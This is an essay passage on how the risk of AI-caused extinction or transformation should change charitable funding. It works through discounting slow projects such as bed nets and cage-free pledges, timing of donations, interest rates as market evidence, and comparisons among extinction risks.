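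Another reason the risk from AI may not build up year after year is that we don't know whether superintelligent AI is even possible, whereas we know that asteroids can cause catastrophes. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that humanity doesn't face this uncertainty afresh each year, and quotes Talbot Page's remark that in such cases "there is only one 'trial.'" The catastrophic hypothesis is either true or false, and waiting another century doesn't change which it is.

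In a simple example, humanity builds ten superintelligent systems over the next century. The experts are 25% confident that every such system would kill everyone and 75% confident that none would. The chance of surviving all ten is therefore 75%, and surviving the first would show that the other nine are harmless. If each system were instead a separate 25% risk, the chance of surviving all ten would be less than 6%.

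Real AI systems are unlikely to be so uniform. If one system turned out to be harmless, that would be only weak evidence that a more capable successor, or a system built by less careful people, would be harmless too. *Extinction risk and longtermism* concedes that some danger might persist after superintelligence arrives unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its rivals.

A small continuing risk of extinction hardly matters for a forty-year project. If Stern's 0.1% annual risk continued after the 25% risk from the AI transition in year ten, the pipes would provide only about 34 fewer healthy years. Over 10,000 years, the annual risk would matter far more than the transition, because humanity would almost certainly die out within that time even if it survived the arrival of advanced AI.

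## Which kinds of work lose most, and which lose little?

The pipes and the sea wall are invented examples with simple schedules. Charities and advocates have published estimates of how soon the benefits of real programmes arrive, ranging from a few months to most of a century.

Bed nets are a common example of work whose benefits come quickly. Their insecticide kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In most countries with a heavy malaria burden, programmes hand out new nets every three years, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. Nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo wear out sooner. More than 80% of children under one sleep under a net just after a distribution, but only about 50% do two years later and about 20% after three. A net gives nearly all its protection within three years, so extinction in year ten would come too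 late to reduce it.

But a two-year-old who doesn't die of malaria might live another sixty years, fifty of them after year ten. If there is a 25% chance of extinction at the end of year ten, the child can expect 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 47.5 more years instead of sixty. That is a loss of 21%, slightly more than the 19% loss for the water pipes. Bed nets therefore look immune to the risk from AI only if a funder counts deaths prevented instead of years of life. Counting years of life is the fairer comparison, because the pipes' benefits are also years of life.

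Much of the work for farmed animals consists of campaigns pressing companies to pledge better treatment, most often to stop buying eggs from caged hens. More than 1,000 of these pledges fell due in 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. Companies seem to keep most of them. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that companies fulfilled 92% of pledges with a 2024 deadline. But pledges can take years to come into effect. Šimčikas, estimating the cost-effectiveness of the animal charity Anima International, treats a Polish pledge won in 2018 and due by 2025 as typical. The European Union might have banned cages anyway by about 2055, so the pledge helps hens for roughly thirty years, starting seven years after campaigners won it.

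New equipment can help animals sooner than changes in diet or breeding. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* notes that a machine for stunning fish or shrimp before slaughter helps animals as soon as someone installs it. Persuading people to eat less beef takes longer to have an effect, because American beef cattle live for 18 to 22 months and farmers have already bred most of the animals they will sell in that time. Switching to slower-growing chickens can take years, because breeders must first raise the birds' great-grandparents, grandparents and parents in turn.

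New laws are slow to pass and often slow to take effect, but they last. A reader of Šimčikas's estimate pointed to an analysis of more than 800 policies put to close referendums in US states. Passing a policy raised the chance it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. That durability makes a law more valuable, but it also means most of the value comes late enough that extinction could prevent it.

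Most of the economic benefits of primary school come after the pupils start work, a decade or more later. Deworming programmes, which treat children for parasites partly in the hope of raising their adult earnings, have similarly delayed benefits. An extra 1% annual risk of extinction has about the same effect as raising the discount rate from 4% to 5%, which lowers the estimated value of deworming by 19%. The benefits of cutting carbon emissions are spread over an even longer period, because much of the carbon dioxide that a power station emits today will still be warming the planet in a hundred years. Closing a coal plant also cleans the local air straight away, and that benefit loses almost none of its value.

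Basic research on wild animals may be the slowest of all. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that promotes research on wild animals' welfare, expects the subject to need about twenty years to become a robust field that decision-makers take seriously. It thought some of the main problems would take 50 to 100 years to solve without help from advanced AI. Scientists don't yet know how to measure the welfare of most wild animals, or even which of them are sentient.

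The table assumes a 25% chance of extinction at the end of year ten. The schedules for the law, schooling and the stunning machine are illustrative.

| Work | When the benefits arrive | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets, counted as protection | Years 1 to 3 | 0% |
| Stunning machine | Years 1 to 10 | 0% |
| Bed nets, counted as years of life | Years 1 to 60 | 21% |
| New law | Years 6 to 45 | 22% |
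| Cage-free campaign | Years 8 to 37 | 23% |
| Schooling, counted as adult earnings | Years 12 to 55 | 25% |
| Cutting carbon emissions | Mostly over decades and centuries | Nearly 25% |
| Research on wild animals | Year 20 onwards | 25% |

The slower projects all lose about a quarter of their value, as the sea wall does. Research that takes twenty years loses barely more than a campaign that takes seven. If the risk were 10%, every loss in the table would be two-fifths as large.

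### Does the danger make other work pointless?

Dickens (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*. If superintelligent AI arrives soon and nobody is on track to align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), Dickens argues, neither moral philosophy nor traditional animal advocacy will be worthwhile, and the first step is to prevent AI from destroying everything of value.

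This is only one of the three futures that Dickens describes, and the essay advises against betting everything on any of them. The reasoning goes wrong when people treat extinction as certain and write off all other work now. A commenter on *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* instead concluded from the work of the research group Rethink Priorities that, even with a 30% chance of imminent AI catastrophe, the other 70% could still make slow work for animals a good bet.

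A worldwide nuclear war, like extinction from AI, would ruin most of what charities are trying to achieve, yet hardly anyone thinks they should all stop and work on preventing one. People who treat AI differently usually believe it is much more dangerous. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI. If all these catastrophes were extinctions and came before a project's benefits, the nuclear risk would reduce the project's expected value by 0.1% and the AI risk would reduce it by 10%.

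None of this addresses the more common reason for switching to AI work, which is that it does more good than other work. Some people therefore think it doesn't matter whether extinction risk makes other work less valuable. They are right about a funder who can support any cause and is confident that an AI safety grant would do ten times as much good as bed nets.

Many funders aren't in that position. A foundation that supports only animal charities has to choose among them, and AI reduces the value of some of their projects far more than others.

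A more moderate claim is that AI takes away 50% to 90% of the value of other work. If work on factory farming kept only 30% of its value, that might justify moving a lot of money elsewhere. But extinction alone could cause a loss that large only if its probability were at least 70%, well above most of the forecasts. Anyone who expects such a loss at a lower probability must also be counting something besides extinction.

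### When people survive but the benefit doesn't

The other reason work might lose value is that AI could change the world so much that present plans no longer make sense. Suppose McDonald's has promised to use only cage-free eggs, and AI then takes over all human work. McDonald's might no longer exist, its new management might drop the promise, or somebody might have invented a cheaper substitute for eggs.

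Some AI researchers who have advised animal charities conclude that a charity should count only the good a project does before transformative AI arrives, and value later effects at about zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. As a crude rule, they suggest ignoring benefits more than ten years away. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* calls this plausible, but warns that charities following it couldn't carry on as usual, because many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference.

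The discount for a pledge becoming irrelevant differs from an extinction discount because McDonald's could abandon its pledge even if humanity survives. The two discounts can also differ greatly in size, as in the cage-free estimate for Poland. For each year, Šimčikas multiplies the share of hens that a pledge keeps out of cages by the chance that the pledge still matters, then adds up the results to get about 26 years of impact. In this estimate, the chance that the pledge becomes irrelevant is 1.5% a year until 2049 and 2.5% a year for the following century. At those rates, the pledge has an even chance of still mattering after 37 years.

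The researchers who favour heavier discounting suggested a steeper schedule, in which the pledge has a 50% chance of still mattering after nine years. If extinction were the only thing that could make a pledge irrelevant, this would imply a 50% chance of extinction within nine years. Hubinger's estimate, which alarmed many people, was a little over 10% within ten years.

Unpredictability alone doesn't reduce a benefit to zero. A pledge that might lapse is worth less, but it still has some value. To count that value as zero, one must also think that the pledge's effects after the transformation are about as likely to be harmful as helpful. A law that gave animals a right not to have their genes altered, for example, might look like progress today but later prevent farmers from breeding hens that feel less pain. It is harder to see how a lapsed pledge about eggs would do much harm.

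Others doubt that the old world would disappear so completely. Most people alive ten years after the transformation would be people who are alive now, and many would still want the food they grew up with. Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and much of the diplomacy and conventional weaponry that existed before the atomic bomb continued to matter. However, some companies have already used a rise of about 40% in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and the arrival of advanced AI would give them a better one.

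Even a high chance of transformation doesn't decisively favour quick projects. A slow project with a one in five chance of keeping its benefits is still the better choice if it would do more than five times as much good as a quick one when those benefits last. A fifteen-year plan could already fail because donors lost interest, a government fell or a war began, and AI adds another way to fail. One rough guess is that AI makes quick work for animals three or four times as attractive as before, relative to slow work. That would change many decisions without ruling out every project that takes more than ten years.

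Preserving a small field may also be worthwhile. If donors stopped funding research on wild animals, its few specialists would find other jobs, and the field would be difficult to restart if AI developed slowly. A modest grant could prevent that, and might be justified even if the research has only a 10% chance of mattering in twenty years.

A project can also lose value if AI goes well. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, says it expects transformative AI to make the world much richer if people handle it safely. That would reduce the need for global health and development charities. A cash grant that would have transformed a poor family's life might then make little difference, because the family would no longer be poor.

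### Counting both reasons together

Suppose a campaign would give hens 100 extra years of life outside cages, all of them after advanced AI arrives. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Years outside cages | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| People survive, but the transformed world erases the benefit | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| People survive and the benefit lasts | 25% | 100 | 25 |

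The campaign is worth 25 years, a quarter of its original value. If extinction were the only danger, it would be worth 75 years. The further loss of 50 years comes from outcomes in which people survive, so extinction accounts for a third of the total loss.

The general formula for benefits that arrive after the danger is

V = (1 − p) × q × B,

where p is the probability of extinction, B is the benefit if nothing goes wrong, and q is the chance that the benefit lasts if humanity survives. In the example, q is 25 ÷ 75, or one third. The simpler (1 − p) rule works only when q is 1.

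A further difficulty is that p and q may depend on the same event. Suppose there is a 75% chance that advanced AI arrives during the campaign's useful life. If it arrives, it either kills everyone or transforms farming so thoroughly that the campaign no longer matters. The hens then benefit only if AI doesn't arrive.

If safety researchers found a way to ensure that AI never kills anyone, the probability of extinction would fall from 25% to zero, but the campaign would still be worth 25 years. The people who would have died would instead live in a world where the campaign is irrelevant. The campaign would also be worth 25 years if AI were certain to kill everyone on arrival, because its value depends only on the chance that AI arrives.

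After the good news, the (1 − p) rule would value the campaign at 100 years, when the true figure is 25. The fuller formula with q left at one third would give 33, which is also too high. When p changes, the funder has to ask what would happen in the cases that are no longer extinctions.

Whether a transformed world erases a benefit depends on the kind of work. A child saved by a bed net still benefits after AI has changed the economy, so q is close to 1 and the simple rule works well. The benefit of a promise about eggs is much more easily erased.

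In the first table, the two projects kept almost the same share of their value. With a 25% chance of extinction in year ten, the child keeps 79% of sixty years, and the cage-free campaign keeps 78% of its thirty. If there is also a 50% chance that people survive year ten but the campaign's later benefits disappear, the child still keeps 79%. The campaign keeps its three years of benefits before year ten and a quarter of the remaining 27, which comes to 9.75 of its thirty years, or about 33%.

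A funder could easily count extinction twice here, as with official discount rates. The yearly rates in the Polish estimate already include the chances of extinction, social collapse, lab-grown meat and the breeding of animals that don't suffer, so the funder shouldn't also multiply the 26 years by (1 − p).

### Work that becomes more valuable

A project may also be worth more in a world transformed by AI. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, argues that funders outside AI should look for such projects now. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, thinks there is at least a 50% chance that AGI or transformative AI arrives within one to six years. Conrad says most grantmakers for animals and global health haven't changed their plans to match.

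The post compares this with the 2024 US election. Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning, but many global health and climate funders had made no serious plans for his victory. After the election, the new administration dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and Congress repealed much of the country's main climate law. The funders could have known that such a change was likely enough to prepare for without predicting the winner.

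For alternatives to meat, preparing might mean spending less on laboratory research and more on regulation. If AI makes it easy to invent good lab-grown meat, the main obstacle may be getting permission to sell it. Conrad suspects that some neglected projects of this kind would be ten to a hundred times as valuable as ordinary grants if AI came soon, but gives no calculation to support this. Conrad is only about 70% confident in some version of the post's argument.

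One commenter found it odd to accept such short timelines and still fund work in another field. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider switching, but thought few would, partly because their knowledge and contacts are in their current fields. The post's advice is for those who stay, so it covers which of their projects AI makes less valuable. It doesn't address whether AI work matters more than all of them.

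Global health funders have begun to look for similar opportunities. In a call for proposals in June 2026, Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, suggested that AI might speed up drug discovery much more than clinical trials, regulatory review or manufacturing. Trial sites in poor countries and officials qualified to approve new drugs would then be scarcer relative to the number of promising drugs. Both take years to develop, so waiting until the drugs arrive to start would leave poor countries behind.

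The same reasoning can change priorities within a field. Wild Animal Initiative expects AI to help with mathematical models of animal populations well before robots can collect blood samples in the wild. If so, scientists could leave some of the modelling for later and concentrate on fieldwork, which would also provide the data that any future AI would need to give sensible advice about wild animals.

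These projects gain value because AI is useful, but some work, such as controls on the ingredients of biological weapons, becomes more valuable because AI is dangerous. Disease surveillance and the habits of international cooperation that go with it might also help governments respond to an emergency caused by AI.

Suppose such controls would be worth 100 units in a world like today's and 300 in a world where AI has made weapons easier to build. With the same three probabilities as before, their expected value is

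0.25 × 0 + 0.50 × 300 + 0.25 × 100 = 175.

The danger from AI has raised their value by 75%, despite a one-in-four chance that everyone dies. But the value of work to prevent extinction from pandemics or nuclear war also depends on how much future there would be to protect.

Projects like this may be uncommon. Most projects that looked good before anyone considered AI won't look much better afterwards, and a funder who finds that AI strengthens the case for everything they already do should be suspicious. For example, AI could make new methods of intensive farming cheaper and crueller, which would make campaigns against them more important, but if those campaigns need years to change the law, they may succeed too late.

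### Beings who might outlive humans

The (1 − p) rule may take too much off work for animals, because some of its benefits might continue after humans die out.

If AI caused human extinction, cage-free pledges for hens would probably produce no further value. Without people to feed the hens or buy their eggs, the farms would close and most of the birds would soon die, so there would be no farm conditions left to improve.

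Wild animals could survive human extinction, but research on their welfare would be useless if nobody were left to apply it. A benefit to them would outlast humanity only if it needed no human upkeep. Eradicating a painful parasite would qualify, since the animals would remain free of it without further help.

Work to influence the AI itself might qualify too. In a comment on Dickens's essay, James Faville objects that some research could be useful even if alignment fails. Work on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, might show people how to make an unaligned AI treat other sentient beings better, including digital minds, if those are possible. This is much more speculative than eradicating a parasite, because nobody knows whether anything researchers do today would influence such an AI.

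Whether wild animals survive also depends on how humans die. An engineered virus might kill every person and leave most other species alone. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could freeze the Earth and kill nearly everything on it. By one calculation, leaving a gap wide enough to keep the Earth in sunlight would reduce the collecting area by about 0.004%. An AI might leave that gap if it cared even slightly about animals, but would otherwise have no reason to.

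The loss for work that needs no human upkeep, then, depends on how likely its beneficiaries are to die out. Suppose there is a 25% chance of human extinction, and wild animals would survive in half of those cases. Eradicating the parasite would lose 12.5% of its later value instead of 25%.

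## Should funders spend sooner if extinction may come soon?

A funder with money for water pipes could instead invest it and give it away later. If the investment does well, the money will pay for more pipes in ten years than it would today. But if AI kills everyone before then, the money will have done no good.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a dollar does the same amount of good whenever the funder spends it, as long as humanity still exists. After a year of earning a real return r, meaning a return on top of inflation, it becomes 1 + r dollars. The chance that humanity survives the year is 1 − h, where h is the hazard rate. Waiting a year therefore does more good in expectation if

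(1 + r) × (1 − h) > 1.

With a 5% return and a 3% hazard, the left-hand side is 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185, so waiting adds nearly 2%. Giving now is better only if the hazard exceeds about 4.8% a year. Over ten years, that hazard would mean a 39% chance of extinction, far above Hubinger's estimate.

Other losses enter the calculation in the same way. If there is also a 0.5% chance each year that someone seizes the fund or its trustees abandon its purpose, the result falls to 1.0185 × 0.995 = 1.0134. If the cost of doing a given amount of good also rises by 1.5% a year, perhaps because other donors take the cheapest opportunities, dividing by 1.015 gives 0.998, so giving now is slightly better.

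Looking only one year ahead can mislead a funder when the annual risk of extinction changes over time. Suppose the risk is 6% a year for ten years and 0.1% a year afterwards. The table shows the expected good from giving $1 later, relative to giving it now, if extinction is the only way the gift loses value.

| Years of waiting | Size of the fund | Chance of survival | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
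| 0 | $1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | $1.05 | 94% | 0.99 |
| 10 | $1.63 | 54% | 0.88 |
| 13 | $1.89 | 54% | 1.01 |
| 30 | $4.32 | 53% | 2.28 |

Spending now is better than waiting one year or ten. But a funder who can wait thirty years will do more than twice as much good in expectation as one who spends now, despite a 47% chance that humanity goes extinct first.

The table assumes that each gift produces its benefits immediately. Delay does less harm when the benefits come long after the gift. The sea wall prevents no floods until year 31, so its benefits come after the dangerous decade whether the funder pays for it now or in year ten. Waiting doesn't change the chance that anyone will be there to receive them, and the money grows by 63% in the meantime. The danger is therefore a stronger reason to hurry with bed nets than with the sea wall, even though the extinction discount is larger for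 the sea wall.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell thinks most donors give too soon. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he argues that people who care as much about later generations as about their own should usually invest most of their charitable money.

The argument depends on why investments pay a return. Most people are impatient and care less about their descendants than about themselves, so they want extra money in exchange for waiting. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives an example in which investors earn 7% a year, of which 2 points compensate them for impatience. The cost of making someone better off by a given amount then rises by only 5% a year. A donor who isn't impatient can invest at 7% and do about 2% more good for each year they wait, compounded.

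Trammell gave other reasons to wait in a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ …* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Later donors will know more about what works. A donor in 1820, for example, could not have known about bed nets. Donors who have already spent everything will also miss any unusually good opportunity that may turn up later.

Trammell weighs these gains against the chance of losing either the fund or the people it is meant to help. After a quick look at foundations and religious orders of the past thousand years, he tentatively put the risk of expropriation or a drift in values at 0.5% a year. He adds the yearly chance of extinction to this figure.

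If waiting gains only 2% a year, a small risk of extinction cancels the gain. With a 7% return, costs rising at 5% and a 0.5% chance each year of losing the fund, waiting is better than spending now only if the risk of extinction is below about 1.4% a year. Hubinger's estimate of a little over 1% a year is close to that limit. The much higher limit of 4.8% was for a donor whose costs never rise, so a funder needs to know how fast costs are rising before deciding whether the risk of extinction is a reason to spend sooner.

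### How much to spend each year

So far the rule has been all or nothing, because it treats the millionth dollar of a year's spending as doing as much good as the first. In practice the best opportunities run out. *estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, for the share of a fund to spend each year:

share = (rη − r + δ) ÷ η.

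Here δ is the yearly chance of losing the fund or its beneficiaries, and η measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, η is 1. The return r then cancels out, leaving a share equal to δ, because a higher return has two opposite effects of equal size. It makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes the future fund larger, so each extra dollar in it does less good.

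Trammell's 0.5% plus the Stern Review's 0.1% annual chance of extinction implies that the donor should spend 0.6% of the fund each year. If the annual chance of extinction is 3% instead, the donor should spend 3.5%, which is almost six times as much but still leaves 96.5% of the fund invested.

The donor can get the same answer by dividing the fund by the number of years it is expected to remain useful. At a loss rate of 3.5% a year, that is about 29 years, so the donor spends a twenty-ninth of the money in the first year. This method also works when the danger passes. If the loss rate is 6.5% a year for ten years and 0.6% afterwards, the fund's expected useful life is about 94 years, most of it after the first ten. The donor should then spend only about 1.1% in the first year, even though the coming decade is very dangerous.

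Wiblin was surprised that a 1% yearly chance of human extinction should make so little difference. Trammell suggested that people who imagine such a risk usually also imagine being able to reduce it. If the danger came from unstoppable rays from space, it would add only one percentage point to the discount rate. But if donors could remove the danger, now would be an exceptionally good time to spend. Trammell therefore thought that anyone who expects transformative AI within about a decade should spend a lot now. This is a reason to spend sooner on AI safety, but not on unrelated work such as installing water pipes.

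A December 2025 forum post, *two arguments against patient philanthropy*, disputes the case for waiting even leaving AI aside. At GiveWell's estimated cost of $3,000 to $5,500 per life, $10 billion would save at least 1.8 million lives today. Invested at 7% for a century, it would become $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had grown as rich as America is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the money would save fewer than 1.2 million lives. The cost of saving a life would have risen by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the fund.

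Trammell replied that giving now may well be better than giving in exactly 100 years, but that some other date would probably be better still. He favours delaying only some spending on global health. His reply is convincing if a fund can wait as long as it likes, but weaker if the risk of extinction is high, because extinction may come before the better date.

### Fast and slow projects

A funder who expects little time to remain can also choose projects that work more quickly. An optimal control model from 2022, which is used to search for the best spending plan over time, covers both when to spend and which projects to fund. In the model, the funder can spend on *fast* interventions, such as pain relief, which help only while they are being funded, or on *slow* ones, such as schooling and animal welfare laws, whose benefits continue for years.

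Let M be the funder's money, x the yearly spending on fast work and y the yearly spending on slow work. The money earns a return r, so it changes each year by

rM − x − y.

Slow work builds up a stock of benefits, B, which changes by

c × yᵅ − λB.

The constant c measures how effective slow work is, and α is below 1 when each extra dollar does less good than the last. The *washing-out rate*, λ, is the share of existing benefits that fades each year, for example because a government repeals a law. For each year, the model adds the good done by fast work to B and multiplies the sum by the chance that AGI hasn't yet arrived. A separate discount covers other dangers. The computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

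In the first of two examples, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Money grows at 5% a year, and the discount for other dangers is 3%. The second example changes only the AGI timeline, to a 50% chance by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and the best plan then puts more money into fast work. Both timelines are illustrations from 2022, not current forecasts.

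A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the slow project provides 1 unit of good in its first year and fades by 5% a year. Its benefits add up to 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 units, compared with 5 for the fast project. The 3% discount lowers the slow project's total to 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5. A 50% chance of AGI within 18 years acts like a further loss of about 4% a year, which lowers the total to about 8. With a 50% chance within eight years, the total is about 6. The first dollar should still go to slow work in both cases, but as the best slow projects run out, the funder will turn to fast ones sooner in the eight-year case.

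The model also gives the funder a chance, 50% in both examples, of learning a year in advance that AGI is coming. A funder who gets this warning spends everything left on fast projects. Without it, any unspent money is wasted. Holding money back is therefore safer when a warning is likely, though a funder who has to spend a whole endowment in one year will soon run out of good fast projects.

The model discounts future benefits by the chance that AGI arrives, whereas a pure extinction discount would use the chance of extinction. It therefore treats slow work as worthless in every world with AGI, including those in which everyone survives. That is too pessimistic for work such as bed nets, whose benefits would continue after AGI arrives.

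One reader thought the exercise bordered on parody, arguing that someone convinced that AGI is a year away should try to influence it rather than rush to buy painkillers. The model's author answered that global health and animal work are worthwhile in their own right. Both have a point, but the reader's objection that AI work outweighs the alternatives matters only to a funder who is free to switch and thinks that more money would make AI safer.

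### Will money still matter after AGI?

Money that a funder saves for later is wasted if everyone dies, and equally wasted if humanity survives but money can no longer do any good. Tristan Cook, who has also modelled spending on AI safety, guesses that capital probably won't be useful after AGI and that donors should give more aggressively.

On that view, h in the simple rule should be the yearly chance that AGI arrives. The expert panel's estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implies about 1.7% a year, so waiting is still better with a 5% return and steady costs. The Summit attendees' estimate of 50% by 2033 implies about 9% a year, and each year of waiting would then lose about 5% of the expected good.

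Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, makes the same assumption when planning personal donations. Dickens would like to give equal amounts each year until the singularity, the point after which money no longer matters, but doesn't know when it will come. If it is equally likely to come in five years or ten, half the fund should be spread evenly over five years and the other half over ten, so 15% of the original fund is given in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a range of possible dates around a median of seven years, giving under the model would start at about 20% in the first year and fall each year after that.

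This plan leaves out investment returns. A commenter argued that funds betting on AI might earn 50–100% a year, which would make waiting to spend far more attractive. Dickens answered that a few years of very high returns are no reason to expect more, because other investors have seen them too.

In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought agree with the commenter. They suggest that large donors could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100, and should spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving itself. By then, donors could hire AI workers instead of struggling to recruit people. At a tenfold return, waiting is better than giving now unless there is more than a 90% chance that everyone dies or the money becomes useless.

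That calculation assumes a dollar does as much good later as today. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, points out that many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow tenfold too. A billion dollars might be half of all relevant giving this year, whereas ten billion could be 1% of it later. According to Carol N, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N favours 30–50%, partly because new organisations need years to learn their work, however much money they get later.

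Carol N also explains why MacAskill worries less than others about acting too late. He thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so a donor could still do a lot of good after the danger of extinction has passed. This is a reason to save money for shaping the future, but not much of one to delay replacing lead pipes, since replacing them does the most good while people are still drinking the water.

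*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), an earlier Forethought paper by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is relevant to timing only for work on AI. It advises people who can start reducing the risk of AI takeover immediately to focus on the possibility that AI soon automates AI research, perhaps by 2027. It suggests that funders plan more for 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. But it doesn't advise them to hold all their money until then, because some work that would pay off in 2035 has to begin now.

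### Do interest rates already reflect the danger?

The funder in these examples earns 5% however dangerous the world is. If other investors also expected extinction, the return should be higher. Someone who would lend at 5% in a safe world would want about 8.2% if there were a 3% chance each year that nobody would be alive to enjoy the repayment. Since 1.082 × 0.97 is about 1.05, the funder would have no more reason to hurry than in a safe world. The danger is a reason to give sooner only if the funder thinks extinction is more likely than other investors do. *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* similarly concludes that, under some conditions, donors should give later as long as they discount the future less than other people do.

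Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to work out what investors believe. They start from the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg,

where r is now the real interest rate and g is economic growth. The discount rate ρ includes the chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to a mixture of lean and rich years. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be rich soon have little need to. Either way they lend less, and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

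Real rates were far below that when Chow and colleagues first made the argument. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In 2021, Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. Anyone repeating the argument in late 2026 should use current yields on long-dated inflation-linked bonds, because the 2022 figures are too old to show what investors think now.

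The evidence that expected growth raises interest rates is fairly good. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, faster growth has tended to follow high real rates on inflation-linked bonds, and forecasts from 89 countries show a similar pattern. But these countries' economies move together and the data cover only a few decades, so the data include fewer independent cases than they seem to.

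The evidence on how people respond to extinction risk is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. During the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less. But a person who expects to die early may still leave money to their children, which nobody can do if everyone dies. People who fear a disaster with survivors might also save more, because they expect hard times.

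Critics doubt that households would respond to the risk of extinction as the theory predicts. A family might plan for the futures in which it survives, much as a losing card player may assume that the one card that could still win will come. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different problem, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings wonderful new products as well as more of the old ones, people might save to buy the new ones. This would weaken the link between growth and interest rates, but not the link between extinction risk and interest rates.

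High interest rates would also be hard to interpret, because they could arise even if nobody feared extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over human work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Wealthier households control more of it, and the expectation of competing for control raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it.

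The method is also too imprecise to detect most of the risks in the forecasts. Hubinger's estimate would add only about one percentage point to annual interest rates over the next decade, and the estimate of 1.2% by 2039 would add less than a tenth of a point. But even with 2% growth and no danger from AI, the simple version of the Ramsey rule predicts a real rate of 3%, almost twice the American 30-year rate at the end of 2022. Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect imminent explosive economic growth or near-certain extinction, but a funder can't use them to tell whether investors put the risk of extinction at 1% or 10%.

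Chow and colleagues suggest that a funder who thinks investors underestimate the danger could also borrow while rates are low and use the money to do good today. If everyone dies, the loan won't have to be repaid, and if AI makes the world rich, repaying it should be easy. But if neither happens, the funder will have to repay it with money that could have paid for later projects.

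## What happens to work on other extinction risks when AI risk is high?

Suppose the funder considering the water pipes could instead pay to prevent a pandemic that might kill everyone. If the funder prevents the pandemic but AI kills everyone anyway, that work won't have saved humanity. The danger from AI therefore lowers the value of preventing extinction from pandemics, nuclear war or asteroids, much as it lowers the value of the pipes.

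The simplest model covers a single period, such as the rest of this century, and leaves aside dangers that return every century. It treats the risks as independent, so whether one disaster is on its way tells you nothing about the others. Humanity survives only by escaping all of them. If the risks are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance of survival is

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

With a 25% risk from AI, a 1% risk from pandemics and no other dangers, S is 0.75 × 0.99, or 74.25%. If the programme removes the pandemic risk, S rises to 75%. The gain is 0.75 percentage points rather than 1 because AI would still kill everyone in a quarter of the cases where the programme stops a pandemic.

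In general, taking d points off risk j raises the chance of survival by d times the chance of escaping all the other risks. That chance is S ÷ (1 − r_j), so

gain in survival = S × d ÷ (1 − r_j).

S is the same whichever risk the funder works on, so the funder can compare two programmes by calculating d ÷ (1 − r_j) for each. If both would reduce their risks by the same number of percentage points, the one that tackles the larger risk is better, because the risks it leaves unaddressed are smaller. In the example, reducing the AI risk by one percentage point adds 0.99 points to the probability of survival, and the same reduction in pandemic risk adds 0.75, so the first is worth 1.32 times as much.

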